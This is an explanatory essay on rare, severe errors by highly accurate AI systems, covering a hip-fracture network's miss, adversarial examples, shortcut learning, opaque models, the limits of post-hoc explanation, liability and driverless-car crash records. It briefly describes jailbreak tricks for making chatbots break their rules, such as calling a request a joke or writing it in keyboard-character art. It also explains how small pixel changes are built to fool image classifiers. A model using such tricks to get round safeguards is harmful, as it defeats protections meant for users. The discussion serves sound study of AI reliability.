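# Rare disastrous errors by highly accurate AI systems, and why they are hard to explain afterwards

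## What counts as a rare disastrous error

Most modern AI systems use machine learning, which means they learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many are right in nearly every case, and some are right more often than human experts. Occasionally, though, such a system fails badly on a case that anyone who does the job would find easy. Researchers disagree about whether these failures will fade as the technology improves, and about whether anyone can explain them afterwards.

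A small example is a neural network that looks for fractures at the top of the thigh bone in hip X-rays, trained on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) gave the network and five radiologists the same 400 images, half of which showed a fracture. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), roughly the chance that a reader rates a random broken hip as more suspicious than a random healthy one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect reader would score 1. The network scored 0.994 and the radiologists 0.969. At its chosen threshold, the network missed nine of the 200 fractures and raised one false alarm, and no doctor in the study did better on either count.

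One of those nine misses was a fracture whose broken parts had moved far out of line, which doctors would consider easy to see. The researchers call it an "inhuman error". They found it while reviewing the network's mistakes on stored images, so no patient under care was harmed. They guess that the network may have missed the fracture because the displaced bone happened to form a curve much like Shenton's line, the smooth curve along the inner edge of the hip that radiologists look for. But they add that "little can be determined from this single error".

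### A working definition

People often call these failures "AI disasters", but the term has no settled meaning. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drafted a definition for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. They start from the "serious AI incident", which includes any death caused by the use or malfunction of an AI system. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The wording follows the United Nations and Red Cross definitions of disaster, and the OECD's introductory page, *Name it to tame it*, presents the scheme as a proposal. The definition depends on the scale of the harm, so a missed fracture that killed one patient would not count as a disaster, but deliberate misuse of a system that worked perfectly could.

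Other writers use the word "disaster" much more loosely. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, warn of "accidental AI disasters" and cite false arrests after face recognition errors as an early sign. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) groups three very different events under the term: a New York lawyer's brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented, an Air Canada chatbot that described a refund policy the airline did not have, and the British Post Office's Horizon system, whose false accounts led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people. Horizon went into service in 1999 and was ordinary accounting software with no machine learning.

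For the argument about highly accurate systems, it is more useful to define a disastrous error more narrowly, as a rare failure with severe consequences that a competent person in the same position would not have made. The word "error" also excludes intentional harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes this distinction by classifying a harmful output as a mistake if the system did not know that the output would lead to harm its developer did not intend.

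All the conditions have borderline cases, including the one about a competent person. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi slowed down at a flooded stretch of road, then drove into the water. Nobody was hurt. The decision was plainly bad, but human drivers also misjudge floodwater, so this error fits the definition less well than the missed fracture does.

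An error that is rare across a whole emergency department may be routine for one kind of patient. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues sorted the network's mistakes, they repeatedly found hips with abnormal bone, for instance from Paget's disease, which distorts the skeleton. The 400 images included six such hips, and the network got half of them wrong, compared with 2.5% of the images overall. Six cases are too few to give a reliable rate. Some serious faults are common. On images from Stanford University's hospital, with the threshold unchanged, the network caught 75% of fractures, down from 95.5%. That would have made it unusable there, but a test with only 40 fractures was enough to reveal the problem.

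### Average case and worst case

Average-case performance is how often a system is right over the inputs it usually receives. A system that makes ten million decisions a day and gets 99.9% of them right still makes 10,000 errors a day. The average doesn't show which decisions were wrong. Accuracy would be 99.9% if all 10,000 errors were misreadings of smudged forms that a clerk would have misread too, and it would be the same if one of those errors instead sent a train through a red signal.

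Worst-case performance is how badly a system does on the inputs it handles worst, however rare they are. Let *p*(*x*) be the frequency of an input *x*, and *L*(*x*) the harm the system does when it receives that input. Average harm is the sum of *p*(*x*) × *L*(*x*) over all inputs, whereas the worst case is the largest *L*(*x*). If the most harmful input becomes a thousand times rarer, its contribution to average harm falls by a factor of a thousand, but the worst case doesn't change. Accuracy is a cruder measure than average harm because it counts all errors equally, regardless of how much harm they do.

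Breaking an average down into groups helps, but it can still hide glaring errors. In the hip study, the network's AUC was 1.000 to three decimal places for both moderately and severely displaced fractures, the groups in which a glaring miss ought to show up. The radiologists' AUC for severely displaced fractures was 0.946. But AUC measures how a reader ranks cases, and a network can rank a broken hip above every healthy one and still score it below the threshold for reporting a fracture.

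The same arithmetic applies to Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers at the top of its search results. In *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), The Star carried a New York Times report on tests by the AI startup Oumi, which checked 4,326 searches and found 91% of the answers accurate in February 2026, up from 85% the previous October. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. If every search brought up an overview, a 9% error rate would mean some 50 million wrong answers an hour; Oumi's own figure is "tens of millions". Google objected that the test questions came from a benchmark that itself contained mistakes, and that they did not resemble what people search for. That is a reasonable objection to the 9% figure, but even a 1% error rate would mean more than five million wrong answers an hour on the same assumption.

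Hardly any of these errors would be disasters. One error in the report gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year the Bob Marley museum opened. But a wrong dose for a medicine would count just as much towards the 9%.

### How reliable are people?

An accuracy of 99.9% is low compared with what people achieve when a mistake can kill. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, roughly estimates that US drivers make one fatal decision in ten billion, based on around one traffic death per 100 million miles and assuming 100 decisions per mile. The best programs for reading handwritten digits, by the post's figures, reach about 99.9% accuracy, and text-generation models from the research group Redwood Research reached about 99.997%, or three failures in 100,000. The drivers' estimated failure rate is about five orders of magnitude lower than that of the text-generation models.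 The post argues that self-driving cars were progressing slowly at the time because the field's usual tests measure average-case performance, while driving requires a machine to match the human worst case.

The death rate is accurate enough. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, gives 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022 and a projected 1.10 for 2025. At 100 decisions a mile, that is one death in about 7.5 billion decisions for 2022 and one in about 9 billion for 2025.

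The weak part of the estimate is its assumption that a driver makes 100 life-or-death decisions a mile, which readers of the post criticised. One pointed out that drivers can correct most wrong decisions a moment later, so fewer than 100 are life-or-death. If only one decision a mile could kill, the drivers' failure rate rises from one in ten billion to one in 100 million, which is still about 3,000 times lower than that of Redwood's models. The comparison also looks less fair, because the models' figure counts every failure and the drivers' figure counts only the failures that nobody caught in time. Another reader suggested that people may be worse than machines at recognising what is in front of them but better at staying out of trouble when they are unsure. For example, a driver who sees something strange ahead slows down.

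Several readers gave engineers part of the credit for human drivers' reliability, because over a century they have designed roads and vehicles around the mistakes people tend to make. One reader said that test drivers steered more precisely with a joystick than with a steering wheel, but crashed more because it was too easy to jerk the joystick to an extreme by accident. On this view, some of the drivers' reliability comes from the design of roads and vehicles, which gives less help to a machine with different weaknesses. Another reader replied that the source of the reliability hardly matters, because if people are safe with existing tools and training and a machine can't use them, the machine is still the less safe choice.

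The post describes its numbers as rough, and its figure of one in ten billion is not a measurement. The objections don't refute its main point, that an accuracy high enough for sorting mail may be far too low for driving a car.

### Finding an error and explaining it

Testers usually draw a sample of ordinary inputs and count the mistakes. An error that occurs once in ten million cases will probably not appear in the sample. Adversarial testing instead searches deliberately for inputs or situations that make the system fail. Arnold and Toner mention a well-known study in which researchers put a few small stickers on stop signs, causing computer vision systems to ignore the signs. An input altered in this way, so that it fools the model but would not mislead a person, is called an adversarial example. Finding a failure through such a search proves that it is possible, but not that it is likely.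 It is harder to say how much a search proves when it finds nothing.

The Adelaide researchers combined ordinary testing with a search for the worst error the network might make. They chose their 400 images at random and created none to trick the network, but a radiologist then examined every mistake.

Finding an error does not explain it. A system is opaque if people can inspect its workings but cannot get reasons from them that a person can follow. Opacity differs from secrecy, since a company can keep a simple formula secret, or publish every number inside a neural network without helping anyone understand its answers. The makers of the hip network could print out all 172 of its layers of calculation. To see what it was responding to, they used saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. The maps highlighted the inner edge of the bone and seldom the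 outer edge, even where the outer edge was visibly broken and the network gave the right answer. This is a useful hint, but it does not give the reason for the network's answers, and the researchers warn that such maps have known failings.

A review of a failure has to establish three things: what happened, what triggered it, and why the system was disposed to it. It can establish some of these without the others. For example, when a driver leaves the road on a bend, the car's data recorder may show the speed, the steering angle and the absence of braking. This establishes what happened, but not the trigger or the disposition. Phone records may then show that a message arrived two seconds earlier, which is a likely trigger. But thousands of people receive messages on that bend and stay on the road, so the review still has to explain why this driver looked down. The driver may have always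 looked at messages while driving, slept for only three hours, or worked for a firm that expected instant replies. A review can also find the disposition without the trigger. If the tyres were bald, the car was clearly disposed to skid, even if nobody ever learns which wet patch started it.

A self-driving car may record what happened better than any human witness could. Engineers may also be able to find the trigger by replaying the recording with one object removed and checking whether the car still swerves. The disposition is harder to explain because it lies in what the system learned, which is opaque. In the case of the missed fracture, the reviewers know what happened and have a guess about the trigger, but they know little about why the network came to rely on one edge of the bone. Owners can act before they have all the answers. Waymo, for example, placed extra constraints on its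 robotaxis after the flood while it was still working on a permanent fix, according to Claims Journal.

There are three competing views of disastrous errors. The first is that machine learning produces them by its nature, because a learned system relies on patterns that people do not use, fails where people would not, and is too opaque for a review to find the cause. The second is that these errors are becoming rarer and are no more opaque than human mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* supports the claim that they are becoming rarer, and leaves mistakes out of its scope partly because more capable systems should make fewer of them. The third is that disasters come from the whole system around the model, including the people who run it. In line with this view, Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that in high-risk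 uses the AI and its human organisation must be reliable together.

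## The view that learned systems fail in their own way and cannot be reviewed

The first view holds that disastrous errors come from the way learned systems work and that a review cannot find their cause. Few writers defend both claims. Machine-learning researchers supplied most of the evidence about strange patterns, while philosophers, legal scholars and critics of explanation software made most of the arguments for the second claim.

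### The discovery of adversarial examples

Much of the evidence for this view goes back to an experiment that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that image-recognition networks classified correctly and searched by computer for the smallest change that would produce a particular wrong answer. The search succeeded for every image on every network they studied. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals, yet in one randomly chosen set the network labelled all of them "ostrich". The researchers named such images adversarial examples.

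The networks tolerated random noise much better than targeted changes. When the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that they were hardly readable, the networks still classified about half of them correctly. Far smaller changes, designed to exploit a classifier's weak points, reduced its accuracy to zero.

Different networks also shared weak points. Digits altered to fool a network with two layers of 200 units also fooled a network with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, although larger random noise never fooled the smaller network. Some altered images even fooled networks trained on entirely separate sets of examples, so the weak points could not all be accidents of one training run.

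Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets in the space of possible images, so rare that random sampling would almost never find one. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), a short history of the rival explanations, mentions an analogy with the rational numbers, which can be found arbitrarily close to any real number even though a random draw has zero probability of picking one. Later work found that adversarial examples fill dense regions, which counts against isolated pockets.

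### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that plain addition could explain the effect. Consider a model that multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a number, called a weight, and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, the model answers "cat". Write **w** for the weights, **x** for the image and **η** for a change to the image. The new total is

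**w** · (**x** + **η**) = **w** · **x** + **w** · **η**

so the change shifts the total by **w** · **η**. Suppose no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε. To push the total up as far as possible, an attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. All the changes then push in the same direction. With *n* pixels and an average weight size of *m*, the total shifts by ε × *m* × *n*.

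A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. If the weights average 0.1 in size and each pixel changes by 0.01, or 1% of the range from black to white, the score can shift by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10. An attacker who made every change push the score down could lower a photograph's "cat" score from 6 to −4. With only 100 inputs, the same changes would shift the score by 0.1.

Random noise has much less effect on the sum. If each pixel went up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes would cancel out. With every weight 0.1 in size, the total would typically move by about 0.1, a hundredth of the change the attacker achieves. A tester could therefore sample noisy images for a very long time without seeing the failure.

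Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that although deep networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. If that made the networks vulnerable, a crude attack should work: changing every pixel by the same amount, each in whichever direction increases the network's error. On handwritten digits, one deep network got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Each pixel was changed by a quarter of the full brightness range, which is visible but leaves the digits easy to read. Training a network on such images cut the failure rate to 17.9%, but when it was still fooled, its average confidence was 81.4%.

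The linear account also has a problem, because it assumes that a network behaves like a weighted sum near a given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the network's behaviour is less linear between an image and its adversarial version than in a random direction. The linear account still shows that tiny changes can add up, and the attack built on it works, but deep networks seem to be doing something else as well.

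Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that such networks do not learn the concepts that determine the right answers, and compared them to a "Potemkin village", a convincing façade with nothing behind it. That fits the first view well, although they also said the altered images were unlikely to occur naturally.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Another explanation puts the cause in the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that photographs contain patterns that people cannot see but that do predict what is in the picture. A network trained only to be accurate will use these patterns along with visible features such as an animal's ears and tail, because nothing in its training favours the features people recognise. An attacker can then change the network's classification by altering the hidden patterns, without changing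 what people see.

They defined this precisely for a choice between two answers. Let *y* be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature is any measurement *f*(*x*) of an image *x*, such as how furry it looks, adjusted so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive, meaning the measurement tends to be higher for cats than for dogs. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image. A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can make the average negative, so that the measurement tends to be higher for dogs.

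To test whether non-robust features help on ordinary images, the researchers built a training set in which every image looked mislabelled to a person. For example, they took a photograph of a dog and altered it very slightly, so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then stored it under the label "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these altered images and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

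The new network learned something useful from the tiny changes, which suggests they were not meaningless quirks of the first network. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, it got 63.3% right, where guessing would get 10% and normal training got 95.3%. On a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it got 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

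In those runs the researchers picked the wrong labels at random. They also tried a harsher version in which every dog was labelled "cat", and every other category got its own fixed wrong label. The visible shapes now consistently matched the wrong label, so a network that learned from them would do badly on normal photographs. The new network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet subset, so it must have learned a good deal from the changes that people could not see.

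This also helps explain why one adversarial example can fool several networks, since networks trained on similar pictures tend to pick up similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues argue that no explanation of a model that relies on such patterns can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. If the explanation mentions only ears and tails, it leaves out part of what produced the answer. If it includes the faint patterns, people reviewing a failure will not understand it.

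The researchers acknowledge that the account does not cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights without using any predictive pattern. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the patterns are not features in the ordinary sense. If they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose descriptions of images from them alone, and the paper concludes that it cannot.

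The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that these patterns are not necessarily defects. Some may be real regularities that people miss, while others may be artefacts of how networks process images, and telling them apart takes further inquiry. If he is right, relying on an unfamiliar pattern is not in itself a fault, and may be part of why some systems outperform experts. Labelling an ordinary photograph "ostrich" would still be an error, but removing every pattern people can't follow could make systems less accurate on ordinary cases.

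### Shortcuts

Some misleading patterns are visible to people. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a "shortcut" as a rule that works on test cases resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures arranged the same way. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned only where the shapes were.

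The network had learned a pattern that was really in its training data. Location predicted the answer perfectly, but so did shape, and so did the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures indicated that people cared about shape.

Larger systems have done the same thing with natural photographs. Networks that recognised cows on grass failed when the cows were on a beach, and a network shown a cat with the skin texture of an elephant classified it as an elephant. More worryingly, a system for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and factored in how common pneumonia was there. The hip network's reliance on the inner edge of the bone could be a similar shortcut, though nobody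 has shown that it is.

Not all of the examples support the idea that machines fail in their own way. Geirhos and colleagues also describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart, until researchers discovered they were smelling the paint. A student who memorises a history book can pass a multiple-choice exam without understanding the subject. The particular shortcuts may still be peculiar to machines, since few people would fail to recognise a cow because it was on a beach.

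### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that two networks trained on the same data often go wrong in different places, which suggests that not every error comes from misleading data. A training process is underspecified when it could produce many models that do equally well on the usual test. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the network's starting weights, determine which one it produces.

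Researchers trained 50 image networks on the same data with the same code, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random choices. On ordinary test images, the networks were right 75.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary images gave little indication of how it would do on the pixelated ones.

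Even on the ordinary test, two of these networks gave different answers for 16% of the images on average. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, they disagreed on 51%. Larger networks that had first trained on 300 million images disagreed less, but still did so on 6% of the ordinary images and 25% of ObjectNet.

The researchers found a similar result in medical imaging. They trained ten versions of a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The versions differed more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. In one pair, the two versions gave similarly reliable risk estimates for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed on the fifth. A hospital comparing their standard test scores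 would have had no reason to choose one over the other.

Underspecification makes it harder to say why a system was disposed to fail. Suppose two such models share the same data, code and engineering decisions and differ only in their random seed, yet one misses a serious case that the other catches. A reviewer who reports the seed has correctly identified what made the difference, but has not explained what the faulty model learned. The study does suggest testing each finished model under the conditions it will meet, rather than assuming that a sound training process produced a sound model.

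### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as good news

The best-known medical example dates from the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit the high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical method that gives each symptom or test result a single weight.

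Another system in the project learned rules that people could read, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know the opposite is true, but the pattern in the data was real. The hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than patients without asthma. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent some of the most vulnerable patients home.

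The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data, but nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, the networks might have rated pregnancy as protective. The project used logistic regression instead of the neural networks. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but its makers could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

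The case is good evidence that an accurate model can contain a dangerous rule that is hard to see, but weaker evidence that the danger is unavoidable. People found the rule before it harmed any patient. Caruana and colleagues later used data on 14,199 of the patients to build a model that was both readable and accurate. It adds up a separate curve for each factor, such as age or heart rate, plus a few for pairs of factors. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, a popular method that is hard to interpret. The asthma effect appeared as a separate term that a doctor could delete. The model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and the researchers suspected that these effects had the same cause as the asthma effect.

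Later work on the same patients supports the assumption that opaque models share such faults. In a readable model reported in *GAM Changer* (2021), the predicted chance of dying jumped by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87, and was lower for patients over 100 than for patients 20 years younger. Two less readable models had the same pattern, but it was harder to spot in them.

### Why safeguards for people may miss these errors

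Organisations have many ways of catching mistakes, but they designed these methods around the mistakes people make. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, give the example of casinos, which rotate their dealers because people get careless when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb before an operation and count the instruments afterwards.

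These safeguards work partly because human mistakes are fairly predictable. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, and those mistakes cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. People do worse when tired or distracted. They also often know when a question is too hard for them, so a person who struggles with calculus is likely to say "I don't know" when asked about it.

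The essay claims that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not make mistakes in this way. Their errors seem to come at random times and on any subject, so a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. It will be just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. A business that asks for help with a plan has to check both that the model understands profit and that it "won't forget what money is".

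This matters for anyone who checks work by sampling it. Suppose a bookkeeper doesn't understand depreciation, the way accounts spread the cost of a machine over its life. An auditor who finds one wrong depreciation entry knows to check the rest. But if the errors are scattered and the bookkeeper is equally sure of every entry, finding one error doesn't help the auditor find the others. The auditor has to check everything or accept that some errors will get through.

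Schneier and Sanders support the claim with examples, not measurements, and they concede that models and people share some weaknesses. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, just as they alter people's answers to opinion polls. Some tricks for getting a model to break its rules, such as saying that the request is a joke, resemble the tricks swindlers use on people. Others, such as spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of keyboard characters, would fool nobody. They also think that new safeguards can exploit the differences between models and people. For example, a user can ask a model the same question ten times in slightly different words without annoying it, then compare the answers.

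### Opacity and explanations added afterwards

The argument that learned systems cannot be reviewed starts from their opacity. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that is relevant to trusting its result. The opacity is essential if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know this. A long calculation may be opaque to someone who has only an afternoon to check it, but this view needs the stronger claim that people could not understand some learned systems however long they had.

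Wood and Rebera (2026) defend a recent version of that claim in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They call a system opaque in practice when it has too many connections for anyone to examine, or when its makers replace it before a review could finish. They call it opaque in principle when nobody is in a position to understand it, for instance because its inner layers have no meaning that people can identify. They hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

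The argument that learned systems are opaque in practice is convincing, but the argument that they are opaque in principle is less so. It rests largely on these systems forming their own patterns without a person overseeing the process, and people might still be able to work out those patterns later. Another reason given is that the mathematics behind a system may not be known yet, but that is a limit of current research, not a permanent one.

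Rather than giving up on opaque systems, they recommend relying on trained human judgment. If a system wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat, a guard can look at the video and see that there is no weapon. The error might kill someone before anybody can step in only if the same system controls a weapon on its own. But Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?* that in medicine, human checks often shrink to quick approvals because staff are short of time and inclined to trust the machine.

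Another response to opacity is software that explains a model's decisions after it has made them, often by training a second, simpler model to imitate the original. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such explanations must be wrong in some cases, because a simple model that always matched the original would make the original unnecessary. A simple model that matches the original in 90% of cases gives a wrong explanation in the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are.

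This limitation is especially awkward when the failure is rare. There is little reason to expect a model fitted to a system's usual behaviour to be accurate about the one case in a million that the reviewer wants to understand, where the system did something bizarre.

Even an imitation that always gives the same answers may reach them in a different way. Rudin's example is a program that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal record but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the US data, a second model could use race to reproduce many of the predictions. The resulting explanation, that the program predicts an arrest because the person is black, would be false because the program doesn't use race. The program could still treat black defendants unfairly, but a reviewer relying on that explanation would look for the fault in the wrong place.

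Another weakness of saliency maps, which the makers of the hip network used, is that they show which parts of an image a network relies on but not how it uses them. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two maps, one marking the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "flute". The maps look almost the same, but someone who saw only the husky map might think it explained the answer.

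Medical researchers have reached similar conclusions. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner (who also led the hip study) and Beam (2021) argue that current methods are unlikely to give doctors what they want from an explanation when deciding about one patient. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, published the same year, warns against requiring after-the-fact explanations of medical AI, which it says give people "ersatz understanding" (quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*). A later review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, lists instability and limited fidelity to the model among the failings of explanation methods.

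Some of these critics still see a use for explanation tools. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit systems for flaws and biases. A map that is unreliable for any one image might still show, over thousands of images, that a network repeatedly focuses on a hospital's metal token. That could help a reviewer find a tendency in the network, though it would not show that the tendency caused a particular death.

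Rudin also rejects the idea that accurate models must be opaque. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict rearrest, takes in more than 130 factors, yet Rudin reports that a model with three readable rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts equally well. For data in tables, such as court or hospital records, readable models often match opaque ones in accuracy. For images, Rudin admits that interpretability is much harder even to define. This argument against explanations therefore also counts against part of the first view, because in some fields people choose opaque models when they could use readable ones.

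### Intellectual debt and negligence

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls the habit of using answers without knowing why they work "intellectual debt". Medicine has long done this. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it relieved pain, and patients benefited. But someone who doesn't know why a thing works has little warning of when a change in conditions will stop it working. Zittrain worries that machine learning is spreading the habit to many other fields, and that the debts will interact as the output of one system becomes the input of another.

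Users sometimes do not know that they are relying on a model they cannot check. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Google replaced the US government's air quality index with an outside company's black-box model during the California wildfires of 2018. Rudin mentions pollution models that rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe. A person deciding whether to go outside could not have checked the reasoning, which was also a trade secret.

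If such a mistake injures someone, a court may have to decide whether anybody was negligent, which broadly means failing to take reasonable care against a harm that a careful person could have foreseen. Andrew Selbst, a law professor, argued in 2020 that AI tools make this test hard to apply, because the people who use them cannot predict the tools' errors or allow for them. Yavar Bathaee, a lawyer, had argued in 2018 that if even the makers of an opaque system can't foresee what it will do, a court can infer little from its behaviour about what they intended or should have expected.

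Suppose a doctor had relied on the hip network and sent home the patient with the badly displaced fracture. The doctor might have known that the network missed 4.5% of the fractures in its test, but would have had no particular reason to expect it to miss an obvious one. The patient could be left with a serious injury and nobody to hold responsible.

Much would depend on how broadly the court described the risk. Hardly anyone could have foreseen that the network would miss a displaced fracture because the bone formed a familiar curve. But anyone who had read the test results could have foreseen that it would miss some fractures, and might have asked why no person was checking the scans. Wood and Rebera add that using an opaque system may itself be negligent if its users can foresee that its unpredictability will lead to danger. On that reasoning, a hospital could not defend itself simply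 by saying that nobody understood the network, because the hospital knew that when it decided to use the network.

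## The view that the errors are shrinking and no harder to explain than human ones

Supporters of the second view accept that highly accurate systems sometimes fail badly, but they see the failures as ordinary engineering faults. They expect better models and safeguards to reduce them. They also doubt that people can explain their own blunders much better than engineers can explain a machine's.

### Why Google DeepMind sets mistakes aside

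Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025, divides the dangers of advanced AI into four kinds. It leaves mistakes outside its scope and plans defences against two other kinds: deliberate misuse by people, and misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.

Part of the reasoning is that mistakes, unlike deliberate attacks, are not aimed at the weak points in a system's defences, so ordinary testing and safety engineering can do much more to prevent them. The researchers think these practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and expect them to work about as well on AI. Mistakes also come from a lack of ability or information, so much of the remedy is "simply to make AI systems more capable", which companies are trying to do anyway.

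The researchers see two settings where a mistake could still be catastrophic. An AI doing scientific research might develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger, and armed forces might deploy unreliable systems because they fear falling behind a rival. The researchers also expect mistakes to do more harm as AI systems act more on their own. For example, doctors often pass on important information in conversation, and a system that reads only the digital records would miss it.

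Two definitions limit the paper's support for the second view. "Severe harm" means harm on a scale that affects humanity, so sending a patient home with a broken hip falls far below it. The paper also uses "knowing" very broadly, to cover any reason for a harmful output that lies in the model or its training, even if the model cannot state it. One of its examples of misalignment is a lending model with a learned bias against a minority group. By that standard, an error caused by a learned shortcut might count as misalignment, which the researchers consider an unsolved problem. They set aside mainly mistakes in which the system lacked some fact about the outside world.

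### The driverless-car record

Driverless cars provide the best evidence that a machine can outperform people at a task where errors can injure people. Waymo, the company whose robotaxi drove into floodwater, publishes a running comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Per mile, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers did, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. That is about three serious crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

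Reported crash rates for self-driving cars and human drivers are not directly comparable, because companies must report even slight bumps, while people leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo takes its human figures from police records in the areas where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also raises the human rate to account for unreported cases. It counts all its own crashes, regardless of fault.

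The comparison still does not adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human average also includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo addresses the age of the cars by citing a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its vehicles had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*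 (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. Counting all crashes, Waymo had 76% fewer than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to rely on Waymo for its mileage. Other companies do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot work out how often their cars crash.

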